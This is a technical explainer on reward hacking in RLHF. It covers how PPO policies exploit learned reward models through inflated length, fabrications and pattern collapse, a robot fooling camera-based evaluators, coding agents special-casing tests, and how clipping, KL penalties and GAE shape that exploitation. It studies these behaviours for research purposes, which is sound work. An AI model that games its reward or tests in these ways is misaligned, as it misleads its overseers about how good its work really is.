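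One study ran PPO with 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter policy from the Tulu 3 family, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on a reward-model benchmark produced policies with similar performance, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts came from a different dataset than the PPO prompts. Several of the benchmark's top scorers hardly improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

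Best-of-16 moves at most about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, so the reward model scores only text that the policy would write anyway. PPO can move further, which may be why benchmark scores predict its results less well. But Malik and colleagues did not examine what the poorly performing policies had learned, so some of the poor performance could come from slow learning instead of exploitation. They also reported only the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show any later decline.

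A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on how difficult the test pairs are. Zheng and colleagues found that their Chinese reward model was more accurate than their English one. They attributed this to the data, since one response was clearly better in most Chinese pairs, while many English pairs were close in quality. During PPO, the reward model often has to distinguish between responses of similar quality, because they all come from the same policy.

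### Almost no proxy is safe for every policy

A stronger requirement than accuracy is that the proxy never rewards a change for the worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the true reward.

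Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy pays 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although it earns twice as much true reward. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

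Once the robot can act at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen every time earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If policies can vary freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. If neither sum is constant and the two sets of weights don't effectively point in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a freely varying policy can make that change.

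The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also include every small variation of at least one policy. The theorem still applies if the set is limited to policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain such variations. With a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

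The result is of little use for predicting what PPO will do with a particular reward model. It proves that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite order, but not whether training would ever move from one to the other or how much true reward would be lost. The definition also counts pairs that hardly matter, such as those where one policy has low proxy reward but happens to do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, a policy nobody would expect training to find.

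The proof also may not apply to language models. There are far more possible policies over long texts than a network with a few billion parameters can represent, so the policies PPO can reach may not include all the small variations the proof needs. This leaves open whether language models' learned rewards are unhackable, but it gives no reason to think they are.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer cares about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. In the table above, the policy at *k* = 5 counts as hacking under this definition because its true reward of 0.46 is below the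 starting 0.50. The policy at *k* = 4 does not, because its true reward is past the peak but still above the starting value.

### Why the same proxy helps first and hurts later

Hackability doesn't explain why the harm so often comes after real improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation, which a task with three actions can illustrate.

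Suppose a policy receives drafts and, for each one, chooses to leave it alone, polish its style or check its facts. The learned rewards for these actions are 0, 2 and 1, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The policy starts by choosing each action a third of the time, so the learned and true rewards both average 1.

The learned reward rises most steeply when the policy replaces idleness with polishing. Fact-checking stays at a third, because its learned reward equals the average of the three. When idleness reaches zero, the learned reward has risen to 1.67 and the true reward to 1.33. After that, the policy can raise the learned reward further only by replacing fact-checking with polishing. It ends up polishing every draft, with a learned reward of 2 and a true reward of 1, which is no higher than at the start.

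In larger problems, the possible policies form a many-sided shape, and each reward is a direction in the space that contains it. If the learned and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from inside the shape in the direction of the learned reward also raises the true reward at first. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn carries the same risk, which grows with the angle between the rewards. In this example, that angle is 60 degrees.

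Karwowski and colleagues simulated this in small gridworlds and other artificial environments. The true reward fell from an earlier peak, by any amount, in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

They also derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop when the gain in learned reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the learned-reward vector. In the example, that length is √2, or 1.41, so the threshold at 60 degrees is 1.22. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit and the second 0.71, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle.

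The proxies in these simulations were mixtures of the true reward and a second random reward, so they did not have the errors of a fitted neural network. The policies came from exact calculation instead of PPO and started from random behaviour instead of a fine-tuned model. The 19.3% is therefore not an estimate for RLHF. The mechanism does carry over to RLHF. A policy first makes the changes that improve both rewards, and once those run out, it starts making changes that raise the learned reward but lower the true reward.

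### Longer answers

Response length is the best-measured exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which the worse response came from prompting a model to be unhelpful.

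To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, the researchers sorted responses by length into 20-token bins. Within each bin, they compared the average learned reward before and after PPO. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the part of the reward gain that doesn't come from longer responses.

They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored the content entirely,

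*R*(*y*) = 1 − |length(*y*)/*L* − 1|,

which is highest when a response has exactly *L* tokens. They set *L* to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared the results with the starting policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
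| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is unreliable because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15.1%. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came from length. Other features contributed more on Stack, probably because its responses were already close to the length limit.

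Some of this may not be exploitation, since a longer answer can contain more information. The length-only policy for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48%. PPO on the length reward must therefore have changed something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

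The comparison shows that PPO gained little more from the learned rewards than from a word count, as far as these judges could tell. The judges may have favoured longer answers themselves, and if so, they would have missed some of the damage.

The reward models seem to be the main source of the length bias. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72. Balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often reduced the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, because much of it had depended on length. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or leaving out very long responses, often shortened the output. But wherever training still raised the reward, responses stayed longer than the starting policy's, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain.

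### Pattern collapse in *Secrets of RLHF*

Zheng and colleagues saw a broader change in behaviour that included length. They started with OpenChineseLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with additional pretraining on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it for two epochs on a million instruction examples and used the result as both the initial policy and the reference policy.

Hired annotators compared 39,000 pairs of Chinese responses, 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on 30,000 of these pairs and tested it on 3,000. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. PPO then ran on 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts, with 128 responses per batch, and each gradient step used 32 responses. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic.

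The researchers ran most of their comparisons of PPO settings on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped these runs once they had enough results to compare the methods. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of how each setting changes the course of training than of the best policy it can produce.

With plain PPO, the policy collapsed into longer, more predictable responses even though the loss and the learned reward looked healthy. Perplexity fell, meaning the policy assigned higher probability to its own text, and the distribution of rewards changed shape and developed a long tail. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the policy had moved outside the range of the reward model's training data.

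Some of the reward model's weaknesses were visible before PPO started. In the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most with the annotators, it tended to overrate longer responses that contained fabrications. In one pair, about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, the shorter response correctly gave his birth date and birthplace and called him a world and Olympic champion. The longer one got both the date and the place wrong, but the reward model scored it significantly higher.

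Their English reward model, trained on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset, had a related fault. It gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to inaccurate ones that sounded helpful. When a user asked for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, the model scored an answer that wrongly called the dish a porridge higher than one that asked for more details.

Early in training, response length and perplexity changed in the same way under every method Zheng and colleagues tried. They suggest that a bias in the reward model may be the cause. PPO's settings did not seem to determine the direction of these early changes, but they made more difference later, when some runs stayed stable and others collapsed.

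A reward model with known faults can still be useful. After the English model was trained with PPO-max, the researchers' recommended combination of settings, human raters preferred it to the model it started from on 62% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the starting model on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%.

### Misleading cameras, Atari games and model judges

In one of the best-known exploits, described by Amodei, Christiano and Ray in 2017, a robot learning from human preferences was supposed to grasp an object. Skalse and colleagues recount that it fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This error differs from the fabrication in the numerical example because the labels themselves can be wrong. If the people comparing behaviours see the same misleading view, they give the wrong label,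 and a reward model that reproduces their labels perfectly will have the same fault. A second camera might fix this, but more labels from the same camera won't.

Learned rewards have also failed in Atari games. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues with many examples, in which the true reward sometimes rose with the learned reward and then suddenly collapsed. These collapses were more abrupt than the smooth average curves that Gao and colleagues measured for language models. A policy that discovers a new strategy can change its behaviour greatly within a short stretch of training.

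Exploits of hand-written rewards are a separate group because they involve no learned reward model. In a boat-racing case from 2016, the programmed reward rewarded collecting power-ups, so the boat circled to collect them instead of following the track. Coding agents that write special cases to pass a fixed set of tests are another example. Such cases show that reinforcement learning finds loopholes, but they are not evidence of how a network fitted to human judgements goes wrong on unfamiliar text.

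More recent cases use language models as judges. For example, *Rubric Dropout* used one to grade medical answers, and Raychev and colleagues used one that wrote out its reasoning to judge stories. In both cases, the policy's gold score peaked and then fell. A policy can exploit such a judge's mistakes just as it can those of a reward model that outputs a single number, even though the judge can explain its verdicts.

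## How clipping limits each update and what it leaves free

Clipping limits how much PPO's objective can gain in one iteration from making a response that the reward model overrates more likely. It doesn't limit the total change over a training run, because PPO measures each change relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, and that policy changes with each iteration.

### The clipped objective

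For each token in the batch, let ρ be its probability ratio, *A* its advantage and ε the clip range. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where the clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and a few gradient steps have since changed that probability, the next step depends on the new value.

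| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Push from this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Up |
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Up |
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Down |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Down |

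While the ratio stays inside the range, the two terms are equal and clipping changes nothing, whatever the sign of the advantage. Outside the range, clipping removes the gradient only if the probability has moved in the direction the advantage favors. If a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, the objective stays at 1.2 times the advantage even if the probability rises further, so the gradient for that token is zero. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.07, the gradient still pushes it back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below the range, but it still pushes the probability down if the ratio has risen above the range.

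The clipping limit is the same for every positive advantage. A token with an advantage of 5 will probably reach a ratio of 1.2 sooner than one with an advantage of 0.5, but the objective stops increasing for both at that ratio. Within one iteration, the probability of an exploit with a very high score therefore can't rise much more than that of an ordinary good response.

The limit applies to each token separately, however, so the probability of a whole response can change much more. If each of 100 tokens starts at a probability of 0.83 or less and rises by 20%, the probability of the response rises by a factor of 1.2^100, or about 83 million, with every ratio still inside the range. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies a stricter, simplified PPO that clips the ratio for the entire response, and notes that the benefits of clipping are not well understood theoretically.

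### Why the ratio can leave the range

Clipping is meant to keep the policy from changing too drastically in a single update, though Lambert describes it as ensuring this. It only removes the incentive to move a ratio further once the ratio passes the limit, and the ratio can leave the range for other reasons. PPO computes the gradient from the ratio before a step, so one large step can take a token's ratio from 1.0 to 1.5. Tokens also share the network's weights, so a step that raises one token's probability changes the probabilities of others, including some whose ratios have already passed the limit. The Adam optimiser, which most language-model training uses, also carries momentum from earlier steps into later ones.

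Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, which trained on a learned reward with a clip range of 0.2. It trained with two implementations of Adam on the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards, and compared the ratios after two epochs.

| | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| Lowest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 |
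| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Approximate KL divergence from the sampling policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 |

Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. In PyTorch's version, the effective constant is much smaller early in training, so the first steps are larger. With the same clip range, one optimiser produced about six times as much KL divergence as the other.

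The difference grew with model size. With GPT-2 XL on a task that rewarded positive sentiment, PyTorch's Adam produced large early spikes in the KL divergence from the starting policy. One run reached 17.5 nats, although its KL penalty was supposed to hold it near 6. Hugging Face took this as a sign of over-optimisation, but had no true reward to check it against.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) shows that clipping can fail to bound the probability ratios effectively. Its alternative keeps the unclipped objective and ends the passes over a batch early when the policy's movement meets a stopping condition. This method significantly outperformed PPO on many continuous control tasks, where the reward comes from the simulator and is not learned.

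### The range moves with the policy

At the start of each iteration, every ratio returns to 1, and the clip range surrounds the updated policy's probabilities. A token whose probability rose by 20% in the last iteration can rise by another 20% in the next.

Suppose an exploit depends on one token, such as an opening word that the reward model scores too highly, and the starting policy chooses that token with probability 0.001. If this probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per iteration, it is 0.001 × 1.2^*n* after *n* iterations.

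| Iterations | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 0.237 |
| 34 | 0.492 |

The ratio never exceeds 1.2, so every update stays within the clip range, yet the exploit grows from one response in a thousand to about half of them. If the probabilities of the other responses shrink in proportion, no single iteration moves the policy by more than about 0.014 nats, but the final policy is 2.7 nats from where it started.

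A tighter clipping range slows the exploit's growth. The exploit reaches 0.49 after 65 iterations with ε = 0.1 and after 127 with ε = 0.05. Training often runs for thousands of iterations, so even the tightest of these ranges would leave plenty of time for the exploit to grow.

Real growth is less regular than in the table. When the exploit has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 256 responses has about a 23% chance of containing it, so early growth would usually be slower. Later growth could be faster if large steps push the ratio past 1.2.

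Keeping the policy close to its starting point requires a limit that doesn't move. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, separate the two jobs explicitly. Their objective charges the policy α for each nat of KL divergence from the fixed reference policy, to prevent reward exploitation. It also charges β for each nat from the current sampling policy, to keep updates stable. They show that the best next policy is

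π_next ∝ π_ref^(α/(α+β)) × π_now^(β/(α+β)) × exp(*A*/(α+β)),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

It's worth following this formula through many iterations with a fixed learned reward *r*. The advantage here is *r* minus an average for the prompt, and that average cancels in the scaling. Without the reference term (α = 0), each iteration multiplies the policy by exp(*r*/β), so after *t* iterations

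π_t ∝ π_start × exp(*t* × *r*/β).

This is the same family of policies as in the earlier example with one fabrication among 1,000 responses, with *k* = *t*/β. If β = 10, the true reward is near its peak at iteration 30, and by iteration 80 the policy writes the fabrication 96% of the time. Doubling β to 20 delays these points to iterations 60 and 160, but the policy still passes through the same sequence, with the same peak and collapse.

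With the reference term, the policy settles down. Setting π_next equal to π_now and solving gives

π_final ∝ π_ref × exp(*r*/α).

β has disappeared. In this idealised case, the limit on each update determines how quickly the policy arrives, and the charge for leaving the reference policy determines where it ends up. PPO's clip plays roughly the role of β, though a hard limit on ratios is not the same as a charge on KL divergence, and a neural network does not carry out these updates exactly.

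Zheng and colleagues tried something close to a fixed anchor by computing the probability ratio against the reference model, instead of the sampling policy, throughout training. They expected this to make training unstable, as learning from an extremely old batch would, but found only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty made training more stable still, but the final policy was worse. They treat the clipped objective as a separate experiment, so this run may not have limited the ratio at all and is not a clean test of an anchored clip range.

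### Epochs, batch size and learning rate

The clip has an effect only if the policy moves far enough within one iteration to reach it. That depends on the number and size of the gradient steps taken on each batch.

The number of steps is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches per epoch. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, one epoch took four steps. With a single epoch and a single minibatch, PPO takes only one step. The ratio is exactly 1 when PPO computes it, so every value of ε gives the same update.

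Suppose each step raises a token's log-probability by 0.02. After four steps, the ratio is exp(0.08), or 1.08, and the token's updates are still the same with ε = 0.1 as with ε = 0.3. After ten steps, the ratio is 1.22, and with ε = 0.2 the token stops contributing to the gradient. Without clipping, the ratio would reach 1.38 after 16 steps. At double the learning rate, it would pass 1.2 after five steps. If the learning rate were high enough for one step to add 0.3 to the log-probability, the ratio would reach 1.35 before clipping could take effect.

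If the minibatch size stays fixed, a larger batch means more gradient steps before the policy samples again, so ratios drift further and clipping matters more. If the number of minibatches stays fixed instead, a larger batch mainly makes each step less noisy. Larger batches also mean fewer iterations for the same number of responses. The 34 iterations in the exploit example take 8,704 responses in batches of 256 and 34,816 in batches of 1,024.

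In typical RLHF runs, the policy seems to move too little per iteration for clipping to matter much. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every combination of dataset and base model it tested. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic did not meaningfully change the reward curves and, if anything, raised them slightly. The paper concludes that large gaps between the current and sampling policies are rare in RLHF and not as catastrophic as in traditional reinforcement learning. These runs used a learned reward, so the slight increase may not mean that the responses improved.

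Removing the clip can make training fail when each batch is used for many epochs. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, trained policies to build objects such as molecules step by step, so that each object appears with a probability proportional to its reward. Training without clipping was comparable to training with it at four epochs per batch, but became unstable at eight and failed at 16 and 32. The reward was given, so these experiments don't test the exploitation of a reward fitted to human judgements.

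Their objective included a penalty for KL divergence from the sampling policy, which they kept when they removed clipping. But the penalty's weight followed from the goal of matching a target distribution, and they show that the penalty doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. They describe the KL term as setting the direction of each update and clipping as limiting its size. With clipping, extra epochs helped. On a molecule-building task, eight epochs per batch gave the best results for the same number of reward evaluations.

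*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) also found a limit to how many times PPO can usefully reuse a batch, though not in RLHF. It trained a small PPO agent to choose prompting operations for a language model. Eight epochs worked best, while ten caused instability on some tasks and brought negligible gains on others. The clip range rose from 0.15 to 0.3 during training, and values above 0.3 brought no benefit. Surprisingly, a fixed low range led to destructive early updates, although a low range should restrict updates more.

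That agent's learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the rate that Zheng and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter policy. The two networks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit a general pattern in which clipping matters when a developer takes many or large steps on each batch. RLHF runs often take only a few small steps.

With a learned reward, each additional epoch also moves the policy further based on the same scores, including any that are wrong. If a batch contains one overrated response, eight epochs can raise its probability more than one epoch can, until clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Using fewer epochs slows this down but, like a smaller ε, doesn't stop the reward model from overrating the same kind of response in the next batch.

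### What changing the clip does on a learned reward

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of clip values in RLHF. On their Chinese reward model, changing the clip value had little effect on the results, and clipping did not stabilise training the way a KL constraint did. They list clipping among the techniques of minor importance. One would expect this if the clip rarely took effect within an iteration and the policy's drift accumulated across iterations. However, they judged these shortened runs from training curves, not from human ratings for each clip value.

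*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tests clipping in a variant of PPO that learns from the relative rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Clipping gave more reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, particularly early in training, but slightly less reward at the end. This was again the learned reward that the policy was optimising, so more reward per nat of KL divergence could mean that the policy was improving more efficiently or exploiting the reward more efficiently.

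The best sign that the form of the limit affects exploitation comes from a method that replaces clipping. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a penalty that grows with the square of the policy's movement. Under clipping, a token that has overshot the range in the rewarded direction receives no gradient at all, so nothing pulls it back. A quadratic penalty does pull it back. In a simple version, the objective for one token is

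ρ × *A* − *c*(ρ − 1)²,

which is highest at ρ = 1 + *A*/(2*c*). Beyond that ratio, the gradient reverses. Unlike clipping, this simple version lets tokens with larger advantages move further.

In alignment training, which normally uses a learned reward, the method reduced both the exploitation of verbosity and the loss of other capabilities, and the trained models followed instructions about as well as those trained with competing methods. On reasoning tasks, it matched clipping-based methods and training stayed stable for longer. Because reward models often overrate long answers, the drop in verbosity is evidence of less exploitation. This result doesn't show that a different clip range would have the same effect, since the method changes the shape of the limit as well as its size.

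Gao and colleagues measured a gold reward but used only one clip range. They note that PPO's objective implicitly penalises moving away from a recent policy, which in a well-tuned implementation also makes the KL divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. This implicit penalty appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they say they do not know why.

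The remark is weak evidence about clipping because the comparison tested the effect of adding an explicit penalty to clipped PPO, not of loosening or removing the clip.

A brief literature search found no study that varied epsilon on a learned reward and also measured the true reward, or a gold reward in its place. Such an experiment would modestly extend Gao and colleagues' work by training against the same reward model with several clip ranges, using enough epochs for the clip to take effect, and plotting the gold reward against the learned one. If the curves coincide, epsilon affects only the speed of training.

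The idealised calculation with β predicts that they would coincide, but clipping could behave differently because it doesn't depend on the size of the advantage. With a wide range, the responses with the highest learned rewards gain probability fastest. With a tight range and many epochs, the probability of every response with a clearly positive advantage grows by about the same factor per iteration, so an overrated response loses some of its lead over ordinary good ones. Tight clipping might then allow more real improvement before the exploit takes over, though nobody seems to have tested this. Separate upper and lower limits would complicate this further because they also change how quickly the policy's entropy falls.

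### Reward, advantage and value clipping

PPO implementations contain several other operations called clipping, and they limit different quantities. Reward clipping comes closest to the source of exploitation, because it limits the scores themselves. Zheng and colleagues first normalised each score and then clipped it:

*r*_new = clip((*r* − mean)/standard deviation, −δ, δ).

Suppose the average score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With δ = 0.3, a response that scores 2.45 and an exploit that scores 8 both receive a reward of 0.3. The exploit no longer has an advantage over a slightly above-average response, but it still gets the highest reward available, so PPO makes it more common. Clipping also removes most of the information in the scores. If they follow a normal distribution, about 76% of responses receive exactly 0.3 or −0.3.

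With δ = 0.3, training was more stable than with plain PPO, but only for a time. The learned reward, KL divergence and other measures kept rising together, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that the policy would collapse into fixed patterns with longer training. Dividing the scores by a running standard deviation without clipping them made little difference compared with plain PPO.

The learned reward also couldn't identify the best threshold δ. Runs with different thresholds looked alike early on, but in the second half of training, those with larger thresholds changed the policy more and reached higher learned rewards. The researchers point out that higher learned rewards do not imply better results in human evaluation, so they recommend a loose threshold combined with other constraints on the policy.

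Advantages can be normalized and clipped in the same way as rewards. After GAE computes an advantage for every token, the program subtracts the minibatch mean, divides by the standard deviation, and clips extreme values. Zheng and colleagues found that a tight limit here had effects similar to reward clipping, but they considered the threshold more sensitive and harder to choose, and they advise clipping rewards instead.

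Value clipping limits the critic. As in the original PPO code, Hugging Face's reproduction restricts the critic's predictions in much the same way that ratio clipping restricts the policy. If *V* is the critic's current prediction, *V_old* its prediction when the policy wrote the batch, and *R* the target return, the usual loss is

max((*V* − *R*)², (clip(*V*, *V_old* − δ, *V_old* + δ) − *R*)²).

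Suppose the critic predicted 3.0, the target is 3.9 and δ is 0.2. Once the prediction rises above 3.2, the loss stays at (3.2 − 3.9)² = 0.49, so that token no longer moves the critic towards the target. This prevents sudden changes in the critic, but it can also make the critic adjust too slowly when scores rise quickly. The critic then underestimates most responses, which gives them positive advantages unless the program subtracts the average advantage.

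Zheng and colleagues found that operations on the advantages conflicted with operations on the critic's loss. Training converged both when they scaled the rewards and clipped the critic's loss, and when they normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages. They recommend against mixing these two approaches. *Back to Basics* turned off policy and value clipping together, so its results can't separate their effects.

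Gradient clipping shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, so a few noisy responses can't cause an enormous step. Zheng and colleagues could hardly distinguish the training curves for different limits, but they kept gradient clipping on by default.

The final recipe, PPO-max, clips the normalised rewards, the critic's loss and the gradient. It doesn't exactly match either of the two combinations, and it relies on a KL penalty to constrain the policy. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps with these settings.

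## How GAE spreads a learned score over the actions

The clipped objective uses an advantage for each token, which generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes from the response's single score and the critic's predictions. John Schulman and colleagues introduced GAE in 2015. Its main setting, lambda, determines how much the score affects each token's advantage directly and how much through the critic's predictions.

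### From one-step errors to advantages

Let sₜ be the prompt and the response up to, but not including, token *t*. Let *V*(sₜ) be the critic's prediction of the return from there, and rₜ the reward that lands on token *t*. The one-step error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ*V*(sₜ₊₁) − *V*(sₜ).

The discount factor γ is usually 1 in RLHF. With γ = 1 and no reward before the last token, the one-step error for each earlier token *t* is the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds that token. The error for the last token is the score minus the critic's final prediction, because no return remains after the response ends.

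This error is already an estimate of the token's advantage, but it depends on the critic for everything after the next token. A *k*-step estimate uses the rewards on *k* tokens before it relies on the critic:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(*k*−1)rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^*k* *V*(sₜ₊ₖ) − *V*(sₜ).

The *k*-step advantage estimate equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(*k*−1)δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because the value predictions for the states between the first and last each appear in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel.

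GAE averages these estimates over all *k*, with weights (1 − λ)λ^(*k*−1). The error *l* tokens ahead occurs in every estimate with *k* greater than *l*, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^*l*. So the advantage of token *t* is

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains. At λ = 1 (and γ = 1), the critic's later predictions cancel, and the sum reduces to the total reward from step t onward minus *V*(sₜ).

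Lower values of λ reduce noise in the advantage estimates. Suppose scores have a variance of 1, the critic is perfect, and the uncertainty about the score resolves evenly over 1,000 tokens, so each one-step error has a variance of 0.001. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is the sum of all 1,000 errors, which has a variance of 1. With λ = 0.95, the variance is about 0.01. Both estimates are right on average, because the later errors of a perfect critic average zero. A real critic makes systematic errors, which bias the advantages more when λ is lower.

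### A five-token example

Suppose a five-token response scores 3.9 and there is no KL penalty. The critic's predictions before each token are 3.0, 3.1, 2.6, 3.4 and 3.5. All are correct except the third, which should have been 3.2.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
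| 3 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The middle columns are easiest to compute backward from the last token. With λ = 0.95, the fifth token has an advantage of 0.40, the fourth has 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.48, the third has 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 1.26, and so on.

At λ = 0, PPO lowers the probability of the second token, even though it was slightly better than average, because the critic's value estimate after that token was too low. The third token gets four times the credit it should. At λ = 1, the wrong estimate doesn't enter the second token's advantage. However, the first four tokens all get credit for later improvements, and only averaging over many responses removes this noise.

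The third token's advantage at λ = 1 is still 0.6 too high. But the critic made that prediction before the policy chose the third token, so any other choice would have received the same extra 0.6. The effect cancels over many samples because the policy can't make every token more likely at once. This is why *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the λ = 1 gradient as unbiased even with a poorly trained critic, which only makes the gradient noisier.

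### How much of the score reaches early tokens

With γ = 1, GAE gives the score a weight of λ^*n* at a token *n* places before the end. The remaining weight, 1 − λ^*n*, goes to the critic's predictions for the text in between. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that with λ = 0.95, the score's weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

| Lambda | 10 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 8,192 tokens back |
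|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.999888 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

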